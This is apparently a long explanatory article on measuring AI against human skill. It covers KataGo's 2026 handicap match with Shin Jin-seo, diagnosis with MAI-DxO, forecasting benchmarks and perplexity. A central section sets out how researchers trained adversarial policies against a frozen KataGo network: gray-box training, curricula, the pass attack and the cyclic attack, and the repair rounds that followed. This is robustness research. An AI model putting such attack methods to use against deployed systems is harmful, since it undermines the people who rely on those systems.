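Narrowing the interval to about 10 percentage points either side of 50% would take nearly 100 games. A top professional is unlikely to play that many five-hour games against a machine. Shorter games are easier to arrange, but they measure a different gap, because shorter time limits weaken a person more than they weaken KataGo.

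### Why the winning margin is not the skill gap

Live in the Future uses the scores of the three games to estimate the gap between KataGo and Shin, subtracting Shin's winning margins from the 18-point handicap. The gap is 13.5 points in game 2 and about 7 in game 3. In game 1 it is at least 18, because KataGo overcame the whole handicap. The post concludes that the gap depends on Shin's style of play, but warns that the numbers are only a rough guide and that three games are too few.

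Morse tried the same subtraction for game 3. Shin lost only about 7 points of his lead over the whole game, which is close to fair komi. This suggested that he could keep an even game close if he played Black and KataGo got no komi, but Morse immediately added that he didn't believe that conclusion.

The subtraction fails because a player who is ahead doesn't try to win by as much as possible. Imagine that Shin starts 18 points ahead and can choose between two ways of playing:

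| | Average points lost | Standard deviation | Chance of winning from 18 ahead | Chance of winning from level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated play | 6 | 6 | 97.7% | 16% |
| Simple play | 12 | 2 | 99.9% | Almost zero |

(These chances hold if the points lost follow a normal distribution.) With the handicap, Shin should choose simple play, although he loses twice as many points that way. Subtracting his average winning margin of 6 from 18 would give a gap of 12, but if he chose complicated play against the same opponent, the gap would be 6. Neither gap predicts the result of an even game, because simple play would be useless there and Shin would have to take risks in the kind of position where KataGo is strongest.

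Morse describes the real match similarly. In game 3, Shin deliberately gave up small amounts of points to simplify the position, while trying not to lose too many more by accident. The score doesn't show how many of the points he lost were given up on purpose.

KataGo's behaviour also distorts the margin. A person who is losing will often gamble, and a failed gamble makes the defeat larger. If KataGo instead played to lose by fewer points, the final margins would be small even though it was doing little to win. The subtraction may therefore overstate how many points Shin loses when he plays for points, and understate how well KataGo could do if it were set up to beat him.

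The same problem arises with AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie in 2017. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would give up points when it was ahead. The half-point margin therefore doesn't show how much weaker Ke was.

### Earlier handicap results

Games against Tencent's program Fine Art provide a larger but less formal sample. Professionals can challenge it online and receive a two-stone handicap. Morse estimates that Fine Art wins about 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. In January 2018 it beat Ke Jie after giving him the same handicap.

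If Shin's chance against KataGo had been only 10% per game, he would have won at least two of the three games about 3% of the time. This is some evidence that he did better than professionals usually do against Fine Art. That may be because he is considerably stronger than most of them and had five hours per game, while the online players get about a minute a move and have little at stake. The programs and their settings also differ. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that a typical professional playing at ordinary online speed needs more than two stones.

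In the best-known claim about a gap in stones, DeepMind said the AlphaGo version that played Ke Jie was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. By the formula above, three stones is a lead of about 35 points. Because the older version had beaten Lee, many Go players took this to mean that top professionals would need at least three stones against the new one.

DeepMind then clarified that the figure came from games between the two versions and did not apply to games against people. This caution is justified because a program that trains on games against itself and its predecessors can learn to exploit mistakes that those programs make and people don't. The older version might need three stones against its successor while a professional of similar strength needed two. Gaps in stones, like gaps in Elo ratings, therefore can't safely be added up along a chain of players.

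### How far away is perfect play?

Long before programs could beat professionals, Go players speculated about how many handicap stones a top professional would need against God, meaning a perfect player. A common answer was three. This was a guess, because nobody had any way to measure a perfect player's strength.

Morse is fairly confident that the Go program KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He would also be surprised if a perfect player gained more than komi, 7 or 8 points, over a whole game. His main reason is that the best programs can barely beat one another. In their games he sees very few errors of a full point, only a gradual loss of tenths of a point.

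Two programs can play close games even if both are far from perfect. If each loses about 20 points per game compared with perfect play, and this amount rarely varies by more than a few points, their losses nearly cancel out and the final scores are close. Self-play therefore shows how much the errors vary from game to game, but not their average size. Counts of points lost that rely on KataGo, including Morse's, also leave out KataGo's own misjudgements.

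KataGo's mistakes in solved endgames are also consistent with Morse's estimate. Losing a single point was enough to fail one of those puzzles, so a program could fail many of them and still be within 14 points of perfect play over a normal game.

If Shin is about two stones weaker than KataGo, and KataGo is about one stone weaker than perfect play, then Shin is about three stones weaker than perfect play, the same as the old guess. But the first number comes from three games, the second is one teacher's judgement, and it may not be valid to add them.

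The margin by which a perfect player would beat KataGo also depends on whether that player knows which mistakes KataGo would make. Morse specified a perfect player without this knowledge. A player who had it, the kind of opponent considered in measuring exploitability, could win by far more. The difference between the two is largest in handicap games, where the stronger player starts in a lost position.

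### Chess programs that specialise in lost positions

If a position is lost against correct play, every move leaves it lost, so all moves count equally as perfect play. In Go, players can still rank the moves by points and choose the one that loses by the least, but this can be a poor way of trying to win.

For example, suppose White is behind and has two options. A quiet move loses by 5 points against correct play, and the opponent has a 1% chance of making a mistake big enough to change the result. A trap loses by 15 points if the opponent finds the one correct reply, but the opponent misses it 30% of the time, and White then wins. A player who minimises the loss against correct play chooses the quiet move and wins 1% of the games, while a player who wants to beat this particular opponent sets the trap and wins 30%.

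The developers of Leela Chess Zero offer versions for handicap games on the website Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. A player who starts a knight down loses to a strong engine. For years grandmasters could also beat ordinary engines that started without a knight, because they could exchange pieces until the extra knight decided the game. Shin took much the same approach with his two stones.

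The Leela versions are much harder to beat. They use networks trained for games that begin with a piece missing, and a search designed for opponents who make mistakes. They avoid exchanges, keep the position complicated and play moves whose refutations are hard for a person to find. At fast time controls they regularly beat grandmasters despite starting a knight down. Engines playing in the ordinary, objectively stronger style had struggled to do this.

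The player that does best against people is not necessarily the one that plays closest to perfectly. A standard engine might make fewer errors, as measured by a tablebase, and win more even games against other engines, while an odds version wins more games against grandmasters when the engine starts from a lost position. Lantz makes a similar comparison with poker, where someone who plays perfectly against a drunk tourist wins less money than someone who exploits the tourist's mistakes.

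KataGo's handicap mode is a step in the same direction, but its developers trained it against weaker copies of KataGo, which search fewer positions. People have different weaknesses, such as fatigue, nerves and misjudging who is ahead. Morse thinks that Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences of moves in this match, and that KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions. Even Shin might therefore need far more than two stones against a Go program trained to give handicaps to people.

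The sponsors plan to repeat the match in 2027. Morse expects they may keep the two stones but turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns. If the handicap mode alone were enough to reverse the result, the gap in stones between Shin and KataGo would have grown without KataGo getting any closer to perfect play.

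## Opponents trained to beat KataGo

The odds versions of Leela Chess Zero exploit human weaknesses, and researchers have also trained programs to exploit KataGo's. Such a program is called an adversarial policy, a player trained to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it plays well against others. Wang and colleagues trained two of them in 2022 and 2023. The second won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs can beat that policy.

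### How the researchers trained an adversary

The victim was the strongest rated KataGo network of 2022. It was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. In the game, the adversary could only place stones or pass. While training the adversary, the researchers could run the victim's network on any position but could not read or copy its weights. This is called gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it.

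KataGo trains by playing against itself, but the adversary trained by playing against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When a normal Go program searches, it uses its own network to predict an opponent's replies. The adversary used KataGo's policy output instead, so its search tree contained the moves KataGo was likely to play, including the bad ones. This method treats KataGo as if it did not search. A more exact version runs a full KataGo search for every predicted reply, but it takes far more computation, and the researchers used it only in smaller tests.

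The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game against a strong victim, so Wang and colleagues trained it against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. The second adversary's curriculum began with an early, weak KataGo network without search and moved through ten stronger ones. The last of these then played with search, starting at 2 visits per move and doubling in stages to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next stage when it won more than half of its games, or 75% in the later stages.

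The researchers also tracked how much computing power the attack used, because an attacker with enough of it could train a better Go program, which would not reveal a weakness specific to KataGo. Training the second adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics processor). KataGo had taken at least 15,881, so the attack used 14% as much. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later put KataGo's training at 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the 14% to about 10%.

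### The pass attack

The first adversary exploited how a Go game ends. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, the game ends when both players pass in a row, and stones still on the board generally count as alive. An empty area scores for a player only if no enemy stones touch it. Human players usually agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting.

The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was much stronger. A human player would consider those stones dead and KataGo the winner. KataGo passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, and its scattered stones prevented KataGo's much larger areas from counting.

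This strategy worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Some people blamed its optional settings for passing early in games against people, but Wang and colleagues had switched these off. Still, the attack was fragile. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only about 15% of games, and with 32 it lost none. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it had moves left outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

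### The cyclic attack

With that rule in place, the researchers repeated the training and got a very different adversary. Its attack depends on liberties, the empty points that an opponent has to fill to capture a group. The attack usually goes like this:

1. The adversary places a small group in an area that KataGo will control. By normal standards the group is already lost.
2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
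3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

KataGo could normally save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few liberties. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring, and won by a huge margin, until the adversary played move 189. The researchers think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move.

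For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network may count the liberties of a ring-shaped group several times and so rate the group as very safe. Information about a group spreads through the network from stone to stone, and on a ring it may keep going around. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. This is good evidence that the ring causes the error, though it does not prove that the network counts liberties more than once.

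The cyclic attack is the more revealing of the two. The attacker actually captures the ring, so the win doesn't depend on a scoring convention, and the attack still works when KataGo searches deeply.

### How much search helps

This table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
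|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The visit counts in the last three rows are far above the superhuman threshold of roughly 100. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last figure comes from only 50 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%.

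More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had trained against deeper searches and learned to set longer traps. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to recover came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in games an earlier adversary won against a shallower search. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

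As in the endgame puzzles, extra visits help little until the search reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Here, the search may have to continue all the way to the capture.

### Other programs and Pelrine's games

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary, without further training, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies.

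Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then used the cyclic attack himself, without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on the Go server KGS at the time and had no connection with the research. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including Tencent's Fine Art.

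Pelrine then gave the KGS program handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. Nine stones are worth over 100 points by the formula for handicap games. These wins measured how badly KataGo handles one kind of position, not a general gap in strength. A general gap would make Pelrine more than nine stones stronger than KataGo, yet Shin Jin-seo, a far stronger player than Pelrine in ordinary games, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in 2026 and still lost one game in three. The programs weren't identical, but differences between versions can't explain a contrast this large.

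### Why no rating fits all three players

The adversary's win rate of 97.3% at 4,096 visits can be converted into a rating difference:

400 × log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) ≈ 620 Elo points

Tseng and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo, with 4,096 visits, has a rating of about 5,120 on the human scale. The adversary's rating would therefore be about 5,740, nearly 1,900 points above the best human players.

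The adversary plays like a beginner. In a month on KGS, it played over 2,300 games and was ranked at about 17 kyu. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because its search modeled them as KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, since it often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

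If an amateur beats the adversary 90% of the time, the amateur's Elo rating should be about 380 points higher than the adversary's. That would put the amateur about 1,000 points above KataGo, with an expected win rate of more than 99%, but in reality the amateur would lose practically every game to KataGo.

Fitting ratings to all three sets of results at once doesn't solve the problem. If each pair plays the same number of games and KataGo always beats the amateur, the best-fitting Elo ratings are within about 40 points of one another. They predict nearly even games in every pairing:

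| Pairing | Actual score of the first player | Score predicted by Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| KataGo against amateur | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Amateur against adversary | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The three results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. That may hold for players trying to play well in general, but it did not hold for a player trained against a single opponent.

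Wang and colleagues regard this cycle as a sign that they have found an attack. If the adversary had also beaten amateurs, it might simply have been a better Go player than KataGo.

### Is KataGo superhuman?

The first version of the paper, in November 2022, was called *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. It reported only the pass attack, which worked when KataGo used little or no search. After the researchers found the cyclic attack, they changed "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman". The new title suggests that a program can be superhuman and still lose to an adversary that amateurs beat.

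A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs: strong human players beat the strongest AIs*, disagreed. The argument has some merit, because Pelrine played ordinary games without a handicap and broke no rules. If "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program, the KataGo of early 2023 was not superhuman.

A program can be stronger than any person it plays and still be vulnerable to a dedicated attacker. Professionals who relied on their general skill lost to programs like KataGo almost every time. The cyclic attack doesn't make anyone a better Go player, and it would be useless against a human professional, who would see the danger to the ring of stones. Pelrine could also study many defeats of an opponent that never learned from them, which players can rarely do when the opponent is human.

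The disagreement is partly about which conditions to specify. KataGo was superhuman against players using normal strategies, but not against a strong player who had learned the cyclic attack. Shin's wins in 2026 don't affect this conclusion, since he did not use the attack.

Tseng and colleagues define a stricter standard, human robustness, which a program would meet only if it were consistently superhuman, not just superhuman on average. The test supposes an observer who knows in advance where the program will go wrong and can have a person of ordinary skill play those moves instead. The program fails if the person would reliably and deliberately get a much better result. KataGo fails because an amateur would capture the group inside the ring.

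### Training on hand-built positions

KataGo's developers had already dealt with several weaknesses one at a time. For example, they added many variations of the "flying knife" opening to its training. In December 2022 Wu took a similar approach to the cyclic attack, starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from selected positions in the adversary's games. This share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples.

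This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of its 400 games against a new KataGo network with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of its games against the new network at 4,096 visits and 7 out of 40 at 100,000. It still used a cyclic attack, but with the ring at the side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the old KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%.

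Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks. The first, from December 2023, had received over three times as much of this special training. A further-trained version of the cyclic adversary won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits. A separate adversary found a new method, the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched further. In this attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is surprising because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids.

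Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then used another 293 GPU-days to train a new cyclic adversary, which makes larger, longer rings. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

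Pelrine could use some of these attacks too. He won with the larger ring on his third attempt against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The earlier cyclic variant took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the gift attack worked for him only when KataGo used a single visit.

### Repeated rounds of attack and repair

The second defence automated this process. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and trained them in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary to beat the repaired KataGo.

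KataGo soon learned to beat each adversary over 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114. KataGo remained clearly superhuman, though the training lowered its rating by an estimated 107 Elo points.

KataGo remained vulnerable to new attacks. The ninth adversary, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two other adversaries, trained without any of the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits. Both found new forms of the cyclic attack, but each won only about 5% of games at 4,096 visits.

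To a person, the rings made by different adversaries look like small variations on one idea, and someone who could stop one could almost certainly stop them all. KataGo learned to handle the variants it had seen but did not learn the general idea.

### A vision transformer

The third defence tested whether the type of neural network caused the vulnerability. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large groups. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might process the ring as a whole.

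Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits per move and surpassed them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting, and this was the easiest of his attacks on the defended programs. The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%.

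This rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that both sides misjudge in the same way. They haven't trained a strong Go program in some other way to test this, and they accept that a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

### The defences compared

This table shows how often new adversaries beat each defended program at different search levels. The attacker's compute is a percentage of the defended program's training compute, and includes the training of any earlier adversary it was built on. A dash means Tseng and colleagues don't state a figure for that setting.

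| Defended program | New attack | Attacker's compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, many stones open to capture | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
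| After nine rounds | Cyclic, opening with passes | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The transformer's 467% is high because the transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train, much less than KataGo, while the original adversary had already taken 2,223. The extra training for this attack used less compute than training the transformer, but an attacker starting from scratch would have needed far more compute than the defender.

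All three defences stopped or greatly weakened the original attack, and the first two made new attacks harder to find, but none removed the weakness. The results at 65,536 visits are striking because the adversaries used only 600.

### What successful and failed attacks prove

As with the poker programs, a successful attack sets a minimum for exploitability. Suppose that KataGo and the adversary each play Black half the time and that there are no draws. Two perfect players would then average 0.5 wins per game. KataGo won only 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits, so:

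exploitability ≥ 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473 wins per game

The maximum possible exploitability is 0.5, so by this measure KataGo at 4,096 visits was almost as exploitable as a player who always loses. At 10 million visits, its exploitability was at least about 0.22, or at least 0.08 using the lower end of the confidence interval.

An adversary that wins less than half its games doesn't raise this minimum above zero, so the 42% win rate against KataGo after nine rounds doesn't prove exploitability in the formal sense. It is still evidence that KataGo makes serious mistakes, because the adversary's strategy is weak and an amateur would know how to stop it.

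A failed attack doesn't limit how often a different attack could succeed. The original adversary won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 network, so we can say with 95% confidence that its chance of winning was below 1%. But that limit applies only to that adversary at that search level. More training produced an adversary that won 47% of games, even though KataGo was searching more than twice as many positions.

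It is also hard to tell when an attack has failed. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches. In the nine-round experiment, the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly, so the versions of KataGo they attacked looked robust. The ninth adversary beat all those versions, even when they used deep search. The starting point also seems to matter, since an adversary that began as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps.

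For this reason, Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by the minimum compute an attacker would need to reach a given win rate. The compute used in a successful attack is only an upper bound on that minimum, because a later method may need less.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest KataGo network in these experiments is from May 2024, and KataGo has become stronger since then. In April 2026 the developers announced a "very strong large model" on the KataGo training site. A later 2026 release added support for transformers, which the developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation.

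These announcements concern playing strength, and it is unclear how the new networks would do against a newly trained adversary. Networks that continue to train on the known attack positions should resist the older adversaries, as the May 2024 version did. But that version still lost most of its games to the next adversary.

Switching to transformers may help, but the evidence so far is not very encouraging. As the transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues grew stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary. In 2024, a separate team built a network combining convolutional and transformer layers that was stronger than a convolutional one of similar size. It handled a set of cyclic positions better but still made mistakes on them. A fair test of the 2026 networks would involve training a new adversary against them and reporting its win rate, KataGo's search level and the compute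 used.

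## People and models scored against the same outcomes

KataGo's matches against people and its tests against a solver used different positions, so the results can't be put on one scale. In some other tasks, people and models answer the same questions and are scored against the same ground truth, taken from real outcomes. The difference between their scores measures the model's ability relative to people's. Medical diagnosis, forecasting and text prediction all allow this comparison, but they differ in how far a system could outperform people.

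### Diagnosing simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that runs on existing language models. Lapid (2026) explains in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that most medical AI receives all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, as a doctor does.

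An earlier preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the test. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into simulated consultations, which work like this:

1. The physician or AI system reads a summary of two or three sentences. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped.
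2. The physician or system asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only the findings requested. If the published case doesn't include a test, the model makes up a plausible result.
3. The physician or system commits to one diagnosis.
4. A second language model compares this with the published diagnosis and gives it a score from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

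MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the leading candidate, and a third objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

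The Science study added a set of more typical emergency cases. These are the results according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026):

| Cases | MAI-DxO right | Physicians right | Gap | MAI-DxO's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 47 points | About 1 in 6 |
| More typical emergencies | 80% | 47% | 33 points | 1 in 5 |

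MAI-DxO was far more accurate than the physicians on both sets, but it was still wrong too often for a hospital to safely use its diagnoses without checking them. Its lead was 14 points smaller on the emergency cases, because the physicians scored 11 points higher there and MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower.

Some of MAI-DxO's apparent errors may be scoring mistakes. For the preprint, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded 112 diagnoses, half of them from MAI-DxO. They disagreed with the language model grader on five, and considered its grade too strict on four of those. Even if all four diagnoses were MAI-DxO's, this would explain only about 7 percentage points of its error rate.

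### Which physicians?

The physicians who scored 36% on the hard cases could use textbooks and the internet. Physicians without them scored 22%, so the test conditions alone changed the human score by 14 points.

The human participants in the preprint were 21 generalist doctors with a median of 12 years' experience. They could not search the internet, because they might have found the published cases. They averaged 20%, and the best scored 41%. In practice, generalists would refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team.

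The Science study also left out specialist teams, so it doesn't show that MAI-DxO is superhuman. The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), is therefore premature. Choosing a fair human sample is a separate problem.

The choice of cases probably favoured MAI-DxO too. The journal selects hard, instructive cases, and none of the patients turned out to be healthy. A doctor who first suspects a common, harmless illness is usually right in an ordinary clinic but would do badly here. The preprint also could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

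A separate 2026 study found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, while physicians did so in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, cautioned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

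### The Brier score

A diagnosis in these studies is either right or wrong, but a forecast is usually a probability. The most common way to score one is the Brier score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 100% to something that happens scores 0, and one who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen scores 1. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.)

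Suppose a person and a model forecast the same three events:

| Event | Happened? | Person's forecast | Person's score | Model's forecast | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 80% | 0.04 |
| B | No | 70% | 0.49 | 40% | 0.16 |
| C | No | 20% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.07 |

On the human-relative measure, the model beats the person by 0.11. Its ground-truth score is 0.07, which is harder to interpret than a figure such as 83% of diagnoses because nobody should expect a score of 0.

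To see why, suppose that an event has a true probability q, given everything that anyone could know in advance. A forecaster who says p can expect this score on average:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second part is the forecaster's own error, and it disappears when p equals q. The first part is the same for everyone. A fair die lands on six with probability 1/6, so even a forecaster who always says 1/6 averages 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.14. A forecaster who always says 0% scores 0 until a six comes up, then gets the worst possible score, 1, on that roll.

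The first part, called irreducible error, sets a floor on the average score. The floor is known for a die, but nobody knows the true probability q for an election or a war, so a forecaster's score doesn't show how far they are from the best possible forecast. Go researchers similarly can't tell how far a player is from perfect play.

### Models against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models about events that have not happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters. Parity here means that the difference was not statistically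 significant. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. Its latest results are in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
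|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus bases these scores on logarithms instead of squared errors. A question's score is roughly 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%.

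The summer gap of 0.26 points between the bots and the professionals has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about 6 points in either direction. The bots could therefore have been somewhat better or worse than the professionals, so the result doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good.

Individual results were less favourable to the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, though professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

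Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament. On 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who cites this result, works with Preseen, which develops such bots. First place in a large tournament also requires luck, so a leaderboard is weaker evidence about typical skill than a comparison of teams.

By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best people on traditional questions. He estimated that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems. The Metaculus team comparison supports the claim that AI forecasters equalled the best people, but not yet that they beat them.

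Alexander doubts that this success will carry over fully to other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts (for example, the chance of a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election). When the condition isn't met, the forecast can't be scored against an outcome, but researchers can still check whether a model's forecasts contradict one another.

### Perplexity

The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses is closely related to the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The text itself then supplies the right answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

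perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose the model gave the next four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

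No model can reach 1 on ordinary text, because most sentences can continue in several ways. As with the Brier score, nobody knows exactly what the lowest achievable score is.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people did consistently worse at predicting the next token than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada. The first measured how often people guessed the token correctly. The second estimated human perplexity. Because nobody can write down probabilities for tens of thousands of tokens, participants judged which of two candidates was more likely to be the real one.

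The small models predicted text better than the participants did, though the participants had little practice at this unnatural task and the models had trained on almost nothing else. The result is still striking because the same models were much worse than people at answering questions or writing code.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

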